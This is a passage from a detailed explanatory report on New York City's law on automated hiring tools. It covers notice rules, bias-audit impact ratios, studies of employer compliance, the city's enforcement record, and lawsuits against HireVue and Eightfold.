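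Only people who live in the city are entitled to notice. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at a New York office at least part of the time, or is fully remote but attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city. If the clerk lives in Newark and applies directly to an employer in Manhattan, the employer needs a bias audit but doesn't have to notify her. The law requires neither an audit nor notice if she lives in Brooklyn and applies directly to an employer in Newark.

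A candidate must also have applied for a specific position to be owed notice. An employer can therefore use software to search a résumé bank, or to choose whom to invite to apply, without telling anyone. People the software passes over may never learn that the job existed. The Illinois proposal would have covered some steps before an application, such as targeted job advertising.

### When the ten business days start

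Employers can notify applicants through the employment section of their website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. They must post or send the notice at least ten business days before using the tool, but whether an applicant gets any advance warning depends on the method.

An employer that emails the notice to the clerk after she applies has to wait ten business days, or about two weeks, before scoring her file. She could use that time to ask for an accommodation or find out what she can about the software. An employer that posts the notice on its website waits only once. According to the department's answers, the notice need not be specific to a position, and the employer can start using the tool ten business days after posting it, regardless of when it advertises a particular job. If the notice went up in March and the clerk applies in June, the software can score her as soon as she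 applies, even if she has never opened the page.

The law requires an employer to notify "each such employee or candidate", which suggests a message to each person. The website option lets employers post a general announcement instead. This avoids a two-week pause for every applicant, which would slow hiring for applicants as well as employers. But the clerk learns about the software in time only if she looks for the notice before applying.

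### Asking for another process

The notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but candidates have no right to opt out of the software. Under the 2023 rule, the employer has to include instructions for requesting an alternative process, or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, "if available". However, nothing in the rules "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process". The department's list of what a notice must contain includes instructions for requesting an accommodation, but not an alternative process.

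Under New York City's rule, an applicant can ask for a person to read her application, but the employer can refuse. The rule does not set a deadline for answering her, or forbid the employer to drop her application because she asked. It also gives her no way to dispute a score or have a person review it. Disability law, however, may entitle her to another kind of assessment if a disability affects how the software scores her.

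*Null Compliance* points out that a job seeker can always decline to apply, and calls this a form of opt-out. But declining means giving up any chance of the job, so she has no more choice than under the take-it-or-leave-it terms that Illinois permits. New York's law doesn't require her consent, so employers at least can't cite a ticked box as evidence that she agreed.

### When software "substantially assists" a decision

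The council did not define "substantially assist or replace". The department's rule gives the phrase three meanings, and software is covered if an employer uses its output in any of these ways:

1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
2. The employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

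An employer that automatically rejects the clerk because she scored 66 and the cut-off is 70 relies solely on the output, so the law covers it. Most of the difficulty comes from the second meaning. Suppose three employers rent the same software, which gives the clerk 66 points out of 100. Each combines this score with other ratings out of 100, in different proportions. The last column shows how much her total would rise if the software had given her 96:

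| Employer | Weight of the software's score | Weight of other criteria | Covered? | Rise in her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 51% | Recruiter's rating, 49% | Yes | 15.3 points |
| Hospital | 49% | Recruiter's rating, 51% | No | 14.7 points |
| University | 24% | Four ratings, 19% each | Yes | 7.2 points |

The rule compares the software with each other criterion separately, so it can exempt software with a large influence on the result and cover software with a small one. The law firm and the hospital use the software in almost the same way, but only the law firm needs an audit and a notice. The software's score counts about twice as much at the hospital as at the university, yet the university has to tell the clerk about it and the hospital does not.

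A lawyer for the clerk might use the third meaning to argue that the hospital's software overruled its recruiter. If the recruiter gave her 80 and the hospital requires a combined score of 75, she would have passed on the recruiter's rating alone. The software's 66 lowers her combined score to about 73, so she is rejected. The hospital would reply that it combined two ratings and that neither overruled the other, and the rule doesn't settle which side is right.

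Many recruiters probably don't use percentages. They read a file with the score in view and form an impression, and it is hard even for them to know how much the score influenced them. The employer decides how to describe the score's role, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law provides no formal way to challenge that description.

The rule's technical definitions exclude other software. The rule covers a program only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance, so it probably doesn't cover one that counts keywords and applies weights chosen by a recruiter. The output must also be a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. A recruiter who reads only a chatbot's summaries of résumés could argue that a summary is none of these. The proposed Illinois rules would have covered such summaries.

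Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, objected while the department was still writing the rule. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the draft defined the tools too narrowly, because the council had meant to cover everything that substantially assists human judgment. (Two of the researchers behind *Null Compliance* work at the institute.) *Null Compliance* concedes that a narrow test may encourage employers to rely less on the software, but still favors covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Under that definition, the law firm, the hospital and the university would all have to notify the clerk.

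Under New York City's rule, human involvement alone does not exempt an employer. An employer whose recruiters read every file is still covered if the software's score carries the most weight. Public descriptions sometimes make the law sound narrower. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes the audit duty as applying to employers that depend "solely" on AI, and quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann as saying that employers can escape by claiming some human involvement.

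The test has not changed since July 2023. In summer 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, on the city's rules website, still listed the version that took effect that month. The department's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment.

### 155 students look for notices

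For *Null Compliance*, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports recruited 155 students to look for the notices as a job seeker might. The students came from a large Cornell lecture class, took part for extra credit, and received an hour of training in what to look for.

The list of employers came mainly from Cornell's careers office and consisted of organizations that had hired the university's 2021 and 2022 graduates. The researchers added 100 leading internship providers and the employers they had found in a pilot search that summer. They dropped businesses far from New York, which left 511 employers, and drew 391 at random. The pilot had collected audits from 14 employers, so the list included some that the team already knew had posted one. If anything, this would make compliance look more common than it was.

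Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, each student searched for one employer's documents and then for three more employers'. They looked at the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, for no more than 30 minutes per employer. The researchers told them to record anything that might plausibly be relevant, then checked it and removed the mistakes. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything, which turned up two more audits. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices:

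| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is the most informative, because an employer that isn't hiring in New York has little reason to post a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the law as the researchers understood it. The other seven with an audit presumably thought the law applied to them or were being cautious, and some of them may have sent their notices by email.

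The documents were hard to find, and students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files, often among privacy notices, diversity statements and reports on pay. Even trained students had trouble telling all these documents apart, and only 31% of those they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports.

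An applicant who spent half an hour searching for a notice from each of 100 New York employers would take 50 hours and, at the rate in the table, find four or five. Reading 100 notices at ten minutes each would take about a third of that time. McDonald and Cranor's estimates of the burden of privacy policies assumed that people could find the policies.

The notices could be confusing. Several documents that students took for notices were statements that the company did not use AEDTs or did not rely solely on them. Another employer published a bias audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the software collected and used. The other employers may have put this information elsewhere on their websites, as the rule allows, but an applicant would have had to find a second page.

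### Why a missing notice proves so little

It is tempting to conclude that about 96% of the employers with New York jobs broke the law. *Null Compliance* argues that nobody outside the companies can know this. The paper uses its title for a state of public knowledge in which a missing notice or audit can't be called a violation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the law applied. It lists seven possible causes, which have quite different legal consequences:

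| Why nobody can find the documents | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit legal risk | Yes |
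| It has an audit and notifies applicants by mail or email | Not over the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires website postings to be "clear and conspicuous" |

Consumer Reports sent 387 follow-up emails, and 26 employers completed the survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They could have meant that they used no AI screening software, or that they used it but gave its scores slightly less weight than a recruiter's opinion. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third kept automated employment decision tools out of its New York hiring. With so few replies, these proportions are weak evidence about the employers that didn't answer.

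The researchers could report how many employers had visibly complied, but not how many had failed to, because they didn't know how many of the 267 employers used software that the law covers. Twelve employers posted notices. If those 12 were the only ones using covered software, every covered employer complied. If 120 employers used it, at most 10% of them posted a notice, and if all 267 did, the figure is 4.5%. Some of the 12 may also have posted a notice out of caution when they didn't have to.

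An applicant who finds no notice also can't tell whether the employer scores applicants with software. Suppose that 40 of 100 employers do, and four of those post a notice. Of the 96 employers without a notice, 36 use the software. Before the applicant checks an employer's website, the chance that the employer uses the software is 40%. After she spends half an hour checking and finds no notice, the chance is still 37.5%.

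Complaining is also harder for an applicant, since she would have to suspect a violation she can't see. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Employers could learn a good deal about their own position by listing the AEDTs they use. The law firm WilmerHale advises this in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, because it expects tougher enforcement. The list would stay inside the company unless the city demanded it. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a published study of how AEDTs and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The study might supply some of the missing numbers if it looks at hiring.

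### What the students could not see

The researchers did not let the students submit applications, to protect them from any adverse consequences. The students therefore could not have seen notices that employers emailed to applicants, so the true number of notices is at least as high as the researchers' count. The size of any undercount is unknown, but it would be odd if many employers had chosen email. An employer that emails its notice has to wait ten business days before scoring each new applicant, while a standing notice on its website avoids that delay.

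A bigger limitation is that the sample consists of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and these offer mostly professional jobs. The study can't show what happens to people applying to warehouses, restaurants or shops. Those employers may use screening software more or less often, and may have fewer lawyers to tell them about the law. The payroll clerk's job falls somewhere between these two groups.

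The search was also done early, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor, since few firms had done this work before. Later figures are of limited use because they cover audits rather than notices. Columbia News Service reported in 2024 that a public, crowd-sourced list had reached 25 companies with posted audits, two of which had since removed them. The list includes only what volunteers found, so it can't be converted into a compliance rate, but a slow first few months would not explain a total that low.

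These limits have little effect on the finding about search effort. The students had training, a list of what to look for and half an hour per employer. An ordinary applicant has no such training or list and would have to make the time, so she is unlikely to do better.

### Employers that stopped using the software

Some employers responded to the law by dropping the tools. The employer that replied to Consumer Reports, however, still used AEDTs for jobs elsewhere. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said to Columbia News Service that people had told him they had stopped using AI processes. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said that many clients had contacted it with concerns after the law took effect.

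This evidence is thin: one survey reply and one lawyer's account of what people had told him. An employer can also keep the software and still fall outside the law by having recruiters give its score a little less weight. The clerk could not tell the difference from outside. Still, *Null Compliance* describes this kind of reassessment as the most likely way for the law to change anything, because employers have to examine what their tools do and decide whether they need them.

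If an employer drops its software, a person will review the clerk's application, though she had no right to demand this. It may or may not be better for her. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped that AI would find candidates they would otherwise have overlooked, and worried that older methods such as alumni networks would produce a less diverse pool. No law requires employers to publish how their human reviewers treat different groups, as *Null Compliance* points out, so an applicant who finds a bias audit has no such figures to compare it with.

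## New York City's published bias audits and its enforcement record

If the payroll clerk does find a bias audit on an employer's website, it should give the audit's date, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and tables comparing the tool's results for applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity. The tables contain nothing about her application, and most of the people in them may have applied to other companies.

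The auditor must be independent. The city's rule excludes anyone who helped develop, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in each table is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

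Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio in this example is right at that threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer had advanced. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to meet it or any other threshold. The city's own sample audit, of an invented "culture fit" score, shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. According to the department's FAQ, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though discrimination law still applies.

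The four-fifths rule also does not account for group size. Even if the software treated men and women alike, the numbers advancing from two groups of 100 would differ by ten or more about one time in six by chance. Chance has a larger effect on the ratio in small groups. In another of the city's samples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2% of the data if they justify the omission and publish each group's size and rate.

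Many tools score applicants without selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. Employers often use a higher cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but only 20 men and 10 women reach the employer's cut-off of 70. The published ratio for women would be 1.00, but a ratio based on who advances would be 0.50. The clerk, who scored 66, could count as a success in the audit and still be rejected.

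### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Employers usually learn an applicant's sex and race only if the applicant chooses to state them. The city forbids auditors to guess missing answers, so the calculation leaves out people who don't respond. The audit has to include the number of people left out, but it doesn't have to include how many of them advanced.

This can change the result a good deal. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, along with 5 of 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. The impact ratio for women depends on who those 40 people were:

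| Who the 40 were | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 47 of 140 | 0.67 |
| All men | 55 of 140 | 42 of 100 | 1.00 |

In the last row, women have the higher selection rate, and the men's ratio is 0.94. The same 240 applications can therefore pass or fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

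A reader of the real audit would be worse off than a reader of this table, because she wouldn't know that only 5 of the 40 advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such gaps could move a published figure. If *s* of *n* women advanced and *x* people are of unknown sex, and all of those people were women, then the women's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

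In this example, the women's selection rate could be between 42/140 (30%) and 82/140 (59%). With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.17. The paper recommends that auditors also publish results for people whose sex or race is unknown. Given the figure of 5 out of 40, a reader could calculate the 0.67 ratio.

### Why an audit can't explain one rejection

The clerk could not learn from either number, 0.84 or 0.67, why the software turned her down. In the published figures, 58 of 100 women failed to advance. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, eight more would have got through, but the audit doesn't identify which eight. It also doesn't show whether the men had more payroll experience, which might account for some or all of the gap.

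She would learn no more from a perfect impact ratio. If the parser error that left out three years of her experience is equally common among men and women, the software wrongly rejects both at the same rate and the ratio stays at 1.00.

The tables can still be of some use to her. A low ratio for women might make her suspicious enough to see a lawyer, and the audit may name the vendor, which the notice doesn't have to do. But an applicant who suspects that the tool penalizes older or disabled people will find no figures on either group, because the law requires them only for sex, race and ethnicity.

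### 116 audits in 44 reports

Gerchick and her colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report that the paper cites, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. The gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software only stores and sorts files, and an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the city's definition.

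Some audits also disappeared because employers replaced the old figures with the new year's at the same web address. Another report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, in which case they needed no new audit.

The remaining audits often lacked basic facts. The law requires employers to publish the date they started using a tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. For 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. The law doesn't require employers to disclose this, but an applicant for a payroll job might want to know whether the people in the table were accountants or warehouse staff.

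### Whose applicants are in the tables?

The city generally requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling makes sense for a firm with few applicants, but it can hide what happens at one employer. Suppose the clerk's employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.50. It pools its records with those of other companies that together advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, which the employer can post on its website.

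Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They found what looked like the same results in audits of HireVue tools posted by an airline (JetBlue), a bank (Citizens), a drug company (Pfizer) and a clothing retailer (Burlington). DCI Consulting Group had carried out all four. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which is legal, but a reader of any one audit would not have known that its figures might come from other employers.

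If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. About 16% of the reports used test data and 75% used historical data. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. Some auditors gave fake applicants scores from a random number generator. Those scores differ between groups only by chance, so they can't be used to judge how the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

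Some companies drew confident conclusions from weak evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

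### Results against the four-fifths rule

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. Of the individual sets of comparisons, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. In about two-fifths of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

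*Null Compliance* examined 13 different audit reports from the first months of enforcement, and its results appear more favorable. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, it recorded 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8 and 20% had missing information. If the missing information was the ratio itself, at most 80% of the 386 could have been above 0.8, so the 96% presumably refers only to ratios that the auditors had filled in.

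The 96% and the 53% can both be right because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. A full audit under the city's rule has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits with all 23 would contain at least one low ratio. This is only an illustration, since real ratios are not independent and many audits leave out the smallest groups. But it shows why one low ratio among 23 is weak evidence against a tool.

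Missing data affects most of these figures. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several these applicants were the majority. For the audits that reported how many there were, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if every applicant of unknown background belonged to the group in question. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is extreme, and it can't be true of every group at once. If the applicants of unknown background had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

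Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Under the city's definition, a ratio can't exceed 1, because every group is compared with the most successful one. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, mostly because DCI's method of combining results sometimes used a different group as the baseline. An applicant comparing two employers' audits could therefore be comparing ratios that were calculated in different ways.

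### Why an employer might withhold a bad audit

If an employer commissions an audit that shows a ratio of 0.67 for women, publishing the table gives rejected women and their lawyers evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal agency protects employers from liability for results they publish under a local law.

New York City's law fines an employer that doesn't publish its bias audit up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An employer that also failed to notify applicants could owe more, because missing notices count as separate violations. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fines, and the employer would pay them only if the city found out about the violations.

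The employer cannot legally use the tool while withholding the audit, but it could lawfully avoid publishing the audit by dropping the tool or giving its score a little less weight.

All of these responses would make the published audits look better than the full set. Suppose 20 employers each commission an audit, and 12 of the audits have no ratio below 0.8. If all 12 of those are published but only two of the other eight are, then 86% of the published audits have no low ratio, compared with 60% of all 20. Nobody knows how large this effect is in New York. About half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection contain a low ratio, so many employers evidently do publish unflattering figures, perhaps because they don't regard a single low ratio as dangerous.

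### One problem or seventeen

An employer's decision to withhold an audit depends partly on whether it expects the city to check. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and has a commercial interest in employers taking the law seriously.

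The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Because these violations are only potential and one company may account for several, the count does not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

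Still, the department had chosen the easiest cases to check. It took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, which included them because they had published documents that anyone could read online. The department did not check whether other employers were using tools without an audit, a more serious violation that is much harder to detect.

The review was also fairly casual. DLA Piper reports that the department decided whether companies had complied without using its formal enforcement workbook or the help available from the city's technology office.

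### A complaint system with few complaints

The department has mostly waited for people to complain. The Comptroller described the number of complaints as extremely low and criticized the department for not finding out why. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published in 2024.

This was partly because complaining was difficult. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. An operator advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the department's website gave no clear instructions for complaining online.

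Better telephone routing would help only applicants who already suspect a violation, and applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect one. The department's FAQ page also asks applicants who complain to give the "name and type" of the tool, which even a lawful notice might not include.

Suppose an employer illegally scores 1,000 applicants, 5% of them suspect that software was involved, and a tenth of those call 311. That makes five calls, and at the failure rate the Comptroller found, only one or two would reach the department. The other two percentages are invented, but they wouldn't have to be much lower for no complaints to reach the department at all.

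The clerk also has little to gain from calling. Any fine goes to the city, and the law doesn't require the employer to reconsider her application. She keeps any right she already had to sue for discrimination, but the law gives her no new right to sue over a missing notice or audit. If she complains that the tool discriminated against her, the department will refer her to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law.

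Employers that posted a notice may be the most likely to draw complaints, because their applicants at least know a tool was used.

### Can the city investigate without a complaint?

Accounts differ on whether the law lets the department enforce it proactively. *Null Compliance* reports that enforcement relies on complaints and that the law does not give the department "proactive investigatory or discovery powers". Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it.

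The text of the law supports the Comptroller's view that the city need not wait for a complaint. Under section 20-873, the corporation counsel, the city's chief lawyer, or anyone the counsel designates may bring any court action that is "appropriate or necessary" to correct a violation. Neither this section nor the one on penalties mentions a complaint. The department also started its review of the 32 companies from researchers' lists rather than from complaints.

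*Null Compliance* is right that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no special means of finding violations. It does not let officials inspect hiring software, and employers don't have to register their tools or send in their audits. However, according to WilmerHale, the department has general authority to investigate, and its commissioner can subpoena documents and testimony. The firm is writing mainly about consumer protection, so an employer might dispute how far those powers extend to hiring tools.

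In its reply to the Comptroller, the department attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources. This suggests that the law allowed it to act without a complaint, since a legal bar would have been a much better defense.

### What the city agreed to change

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff in different divisions to handle complaints, and track each one from arrival to outcome. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office, review bias audits more carefully, and monitor whether employers renew them every year. Its investigators would make more use of interviews, documents and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show, for example, whether a recruiter can see an application that the software has ranked near the bottom, which no published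 table includes.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some.

These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations the department accepted. The improvements to complaint handling will help applicants who know enough to complain, but the department rejected the measures aimed at everyone else. It defended its approach by arguing that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but a department that mostly waits for complaints would be unlikely to have such evidence.

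Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws instead require employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. Officials could then check the register for missing renewals, and an applicant could look up an employer in a minute or two. An employer that denied using a covered tool would still not appear in the register, so the agency would also need to investigate some unregistered employers.

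### New leadership in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's report, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Samuel Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they complied with the city's rules. By November, WilmerHale was reporting that the department had more money and staff, had a new research and analytics division, and was paying attention to algorithmic decisions.

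Levine has also shown that the department can contact a whole industry at once. In February, it announced citywide inspections and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies (DCWP, 2026). The campaign targeted agencies that prey on job seekers, and its name, "Fee Free February", suggests that fees were the main concern. A similar letter asking employers which hiring tools they use, and how much weight they give the scores, would help fill the gap in the city's knowledge.

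The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October, after a City Council hearing on the subject, that Levine's plans for AI rely heavily on enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious one to enforce, but no fine or lawsuit under it appears to have become public in 2026. The department blamed resource constraints in its reply to the Comptroller, but that excuse is now weaker.

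## Applicants who sued HireVue, Eightfold and Workday

New York City's record gives applicants little reason to wait for a public agency, and some applicants elsewhere have gone to court themselves. Three of their lawsuits are against software makers rather than employers. An employer has records only of its own applicants, while a vendor may serve hundreds of employers, so one case against a vendor can cover far more people. The suits rely on different laws, all older than most AI hiring software:

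| Defendant | Law | What the applicants allege | What they could win | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Illinois biometric privacy law | It scanned their faces without written consent | A fixed sum for each violation | The applicants withdrew in January |
| Eightfold | Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law | It sold reports on them that they could not see or correct | Damages, and an order to follow the act's procedure | No public ruling on the company's motion to dismiss |
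| Workday | Federal and California discrimination laws | Its software disadvantages applicants by age, race, sex or disability | Compensation, and possibly changes to the software | Hearing in March 2027 on whether they can sue as a group |

### A fixed price for an unauthorized face scan

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other things. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing that it will do so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and the act restricts selling it or passing it on.

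The act lets a person sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for her actual losses if they are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that she doesn't have to prove any harm beyond the violation. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. If a video tool negligently scanned the payroll clerk's face without a release, she could claim $1,000 even if she got the job, and ten thousand applicants in her position could together claim $10 million.

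An employer can still refuse to interview anyone who doesn't sign the release, so the clerk's signature would show as little about her view of the software as her ticked box does. But the act requires the company to hold a signed release, the kind of paperwork that the Illinois Senate took out of the video bill, and this puts an applicant who says she never agreed in a much better position. The act covers the scan but not the judgment that follows, so it doesn't apply to software that scores only a transcript or a résumé.

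### Deyerler v. HireVue

Six Illinois residents sued HireVue in 2022 over video interviews for jobs in the state. They alleged that the software captured the geometry of their faces through their webcams, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Order* (2024). They also alleged that each interview yielded "thousands of data points" and that HireVue used them to assess intelligence, personality, emotional intelligence and social aptitude. They said the company had no public policy on how long it kept this data and had passed it to storage firms.

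HireVue denied collecting or storing biometric data. A former executive said that the scoring tool was an optional add-on, that most customers didn't use it, and that only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, had interviewed with it. If this is right, the tool never scored the other five. An applicant who can see that HireVue is recording her can't tell whether the employer has bought the add-on.

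Judge Jeremy Daniel considered the executive's statement in ruling that an Illinois court had jurisdiction over HireVue, which is based in Utah. He had to ignore it when deciding whether the complaint described a valid claim, because at that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. On that basis, in February 2024, he let the applicants pursue their claims about the missing policy, the missing consent and the disclosure to storage firms. He dismissed their claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data, because they alleged only that it had sold software.

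HireVue also argued that the Video Interview Act displaced the biometric law because it dealt more specifically with AI and job interviews. Daniel rejected this, finding that a company can owe duties under both statutes at once and that nothing in the video act suggested legislators meant to limit the right to sue under the older law. HireVue's reading would have let the video act, which has no penalty, override the biometric law, which has substantial ones. Representative Flowers had warned in 2019 that the video bill would give employers "a way out", and HireVue, a vendor, tried to use it that way. Daniel's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it is a sensible reading of the two laws.

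### The applicants withdraw

In November 2025 Daniel refused to dismiss a revised complaint. On January 20, 2026, the three applicants still named in it dropped the case in a joint filing with HireVue, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported.

The public account gives no reason for the withdrawal. HireVue may have paid the three plaintiffs privately, the evidence may have shown that the scoring tool never analyzed them, or they may have decided that the case would take too much time. Plaintiffs can generally withdraw without a judge's approval if no class has been certified, so any terms can stay secret. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence either that HireVue broke the law or that the claims were weak. The claims had already survived two attempts to dismiss them.

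No court decided whether the software scanned faces in the legal sense or whether the applicants had validly agreed. Other applicants can still bring their own claims if they sue in time, but nearly four years of litigation produced no public finding they can use.

### What an employer must do before using a background report

On the day the HireVue case ended, two Californian job seekers sued Eightfold, which sells software that ranks job candidates. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, insurers and employers. It is familiar in hiring because it governs background checks. An employer that orders a report on an applicant has to follow a fixed sequence:

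1. The employer tells her in a separate document that it may obtain a report.
2. She authorizes this in writing.
3. The employer certifies to the reporting company that it has taken these steps, will follow the rest of the procedure, and won't use the report to discriminate illegally. Only then may the company supply the report.
4. Before the employer rejects her even partly because of the report, it gives her a copy and a description of her rights.
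5. If she disputes something in the report, the reporting company must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete information that is wrong or that it can't verify.

The Illinois and New York City laws include nothing like the last two steps. Those steps would let the clerk see what the employer had received about her before its decision was final, and would legally require another company to investigate her objection.

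The applicant's consent would be no freer than in Illinois, because the act doesn't require the employer to keep considering someone who refuses authorization. The applicants' complaint, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, does argue that a duty to get authorization implies a right to withhold it.

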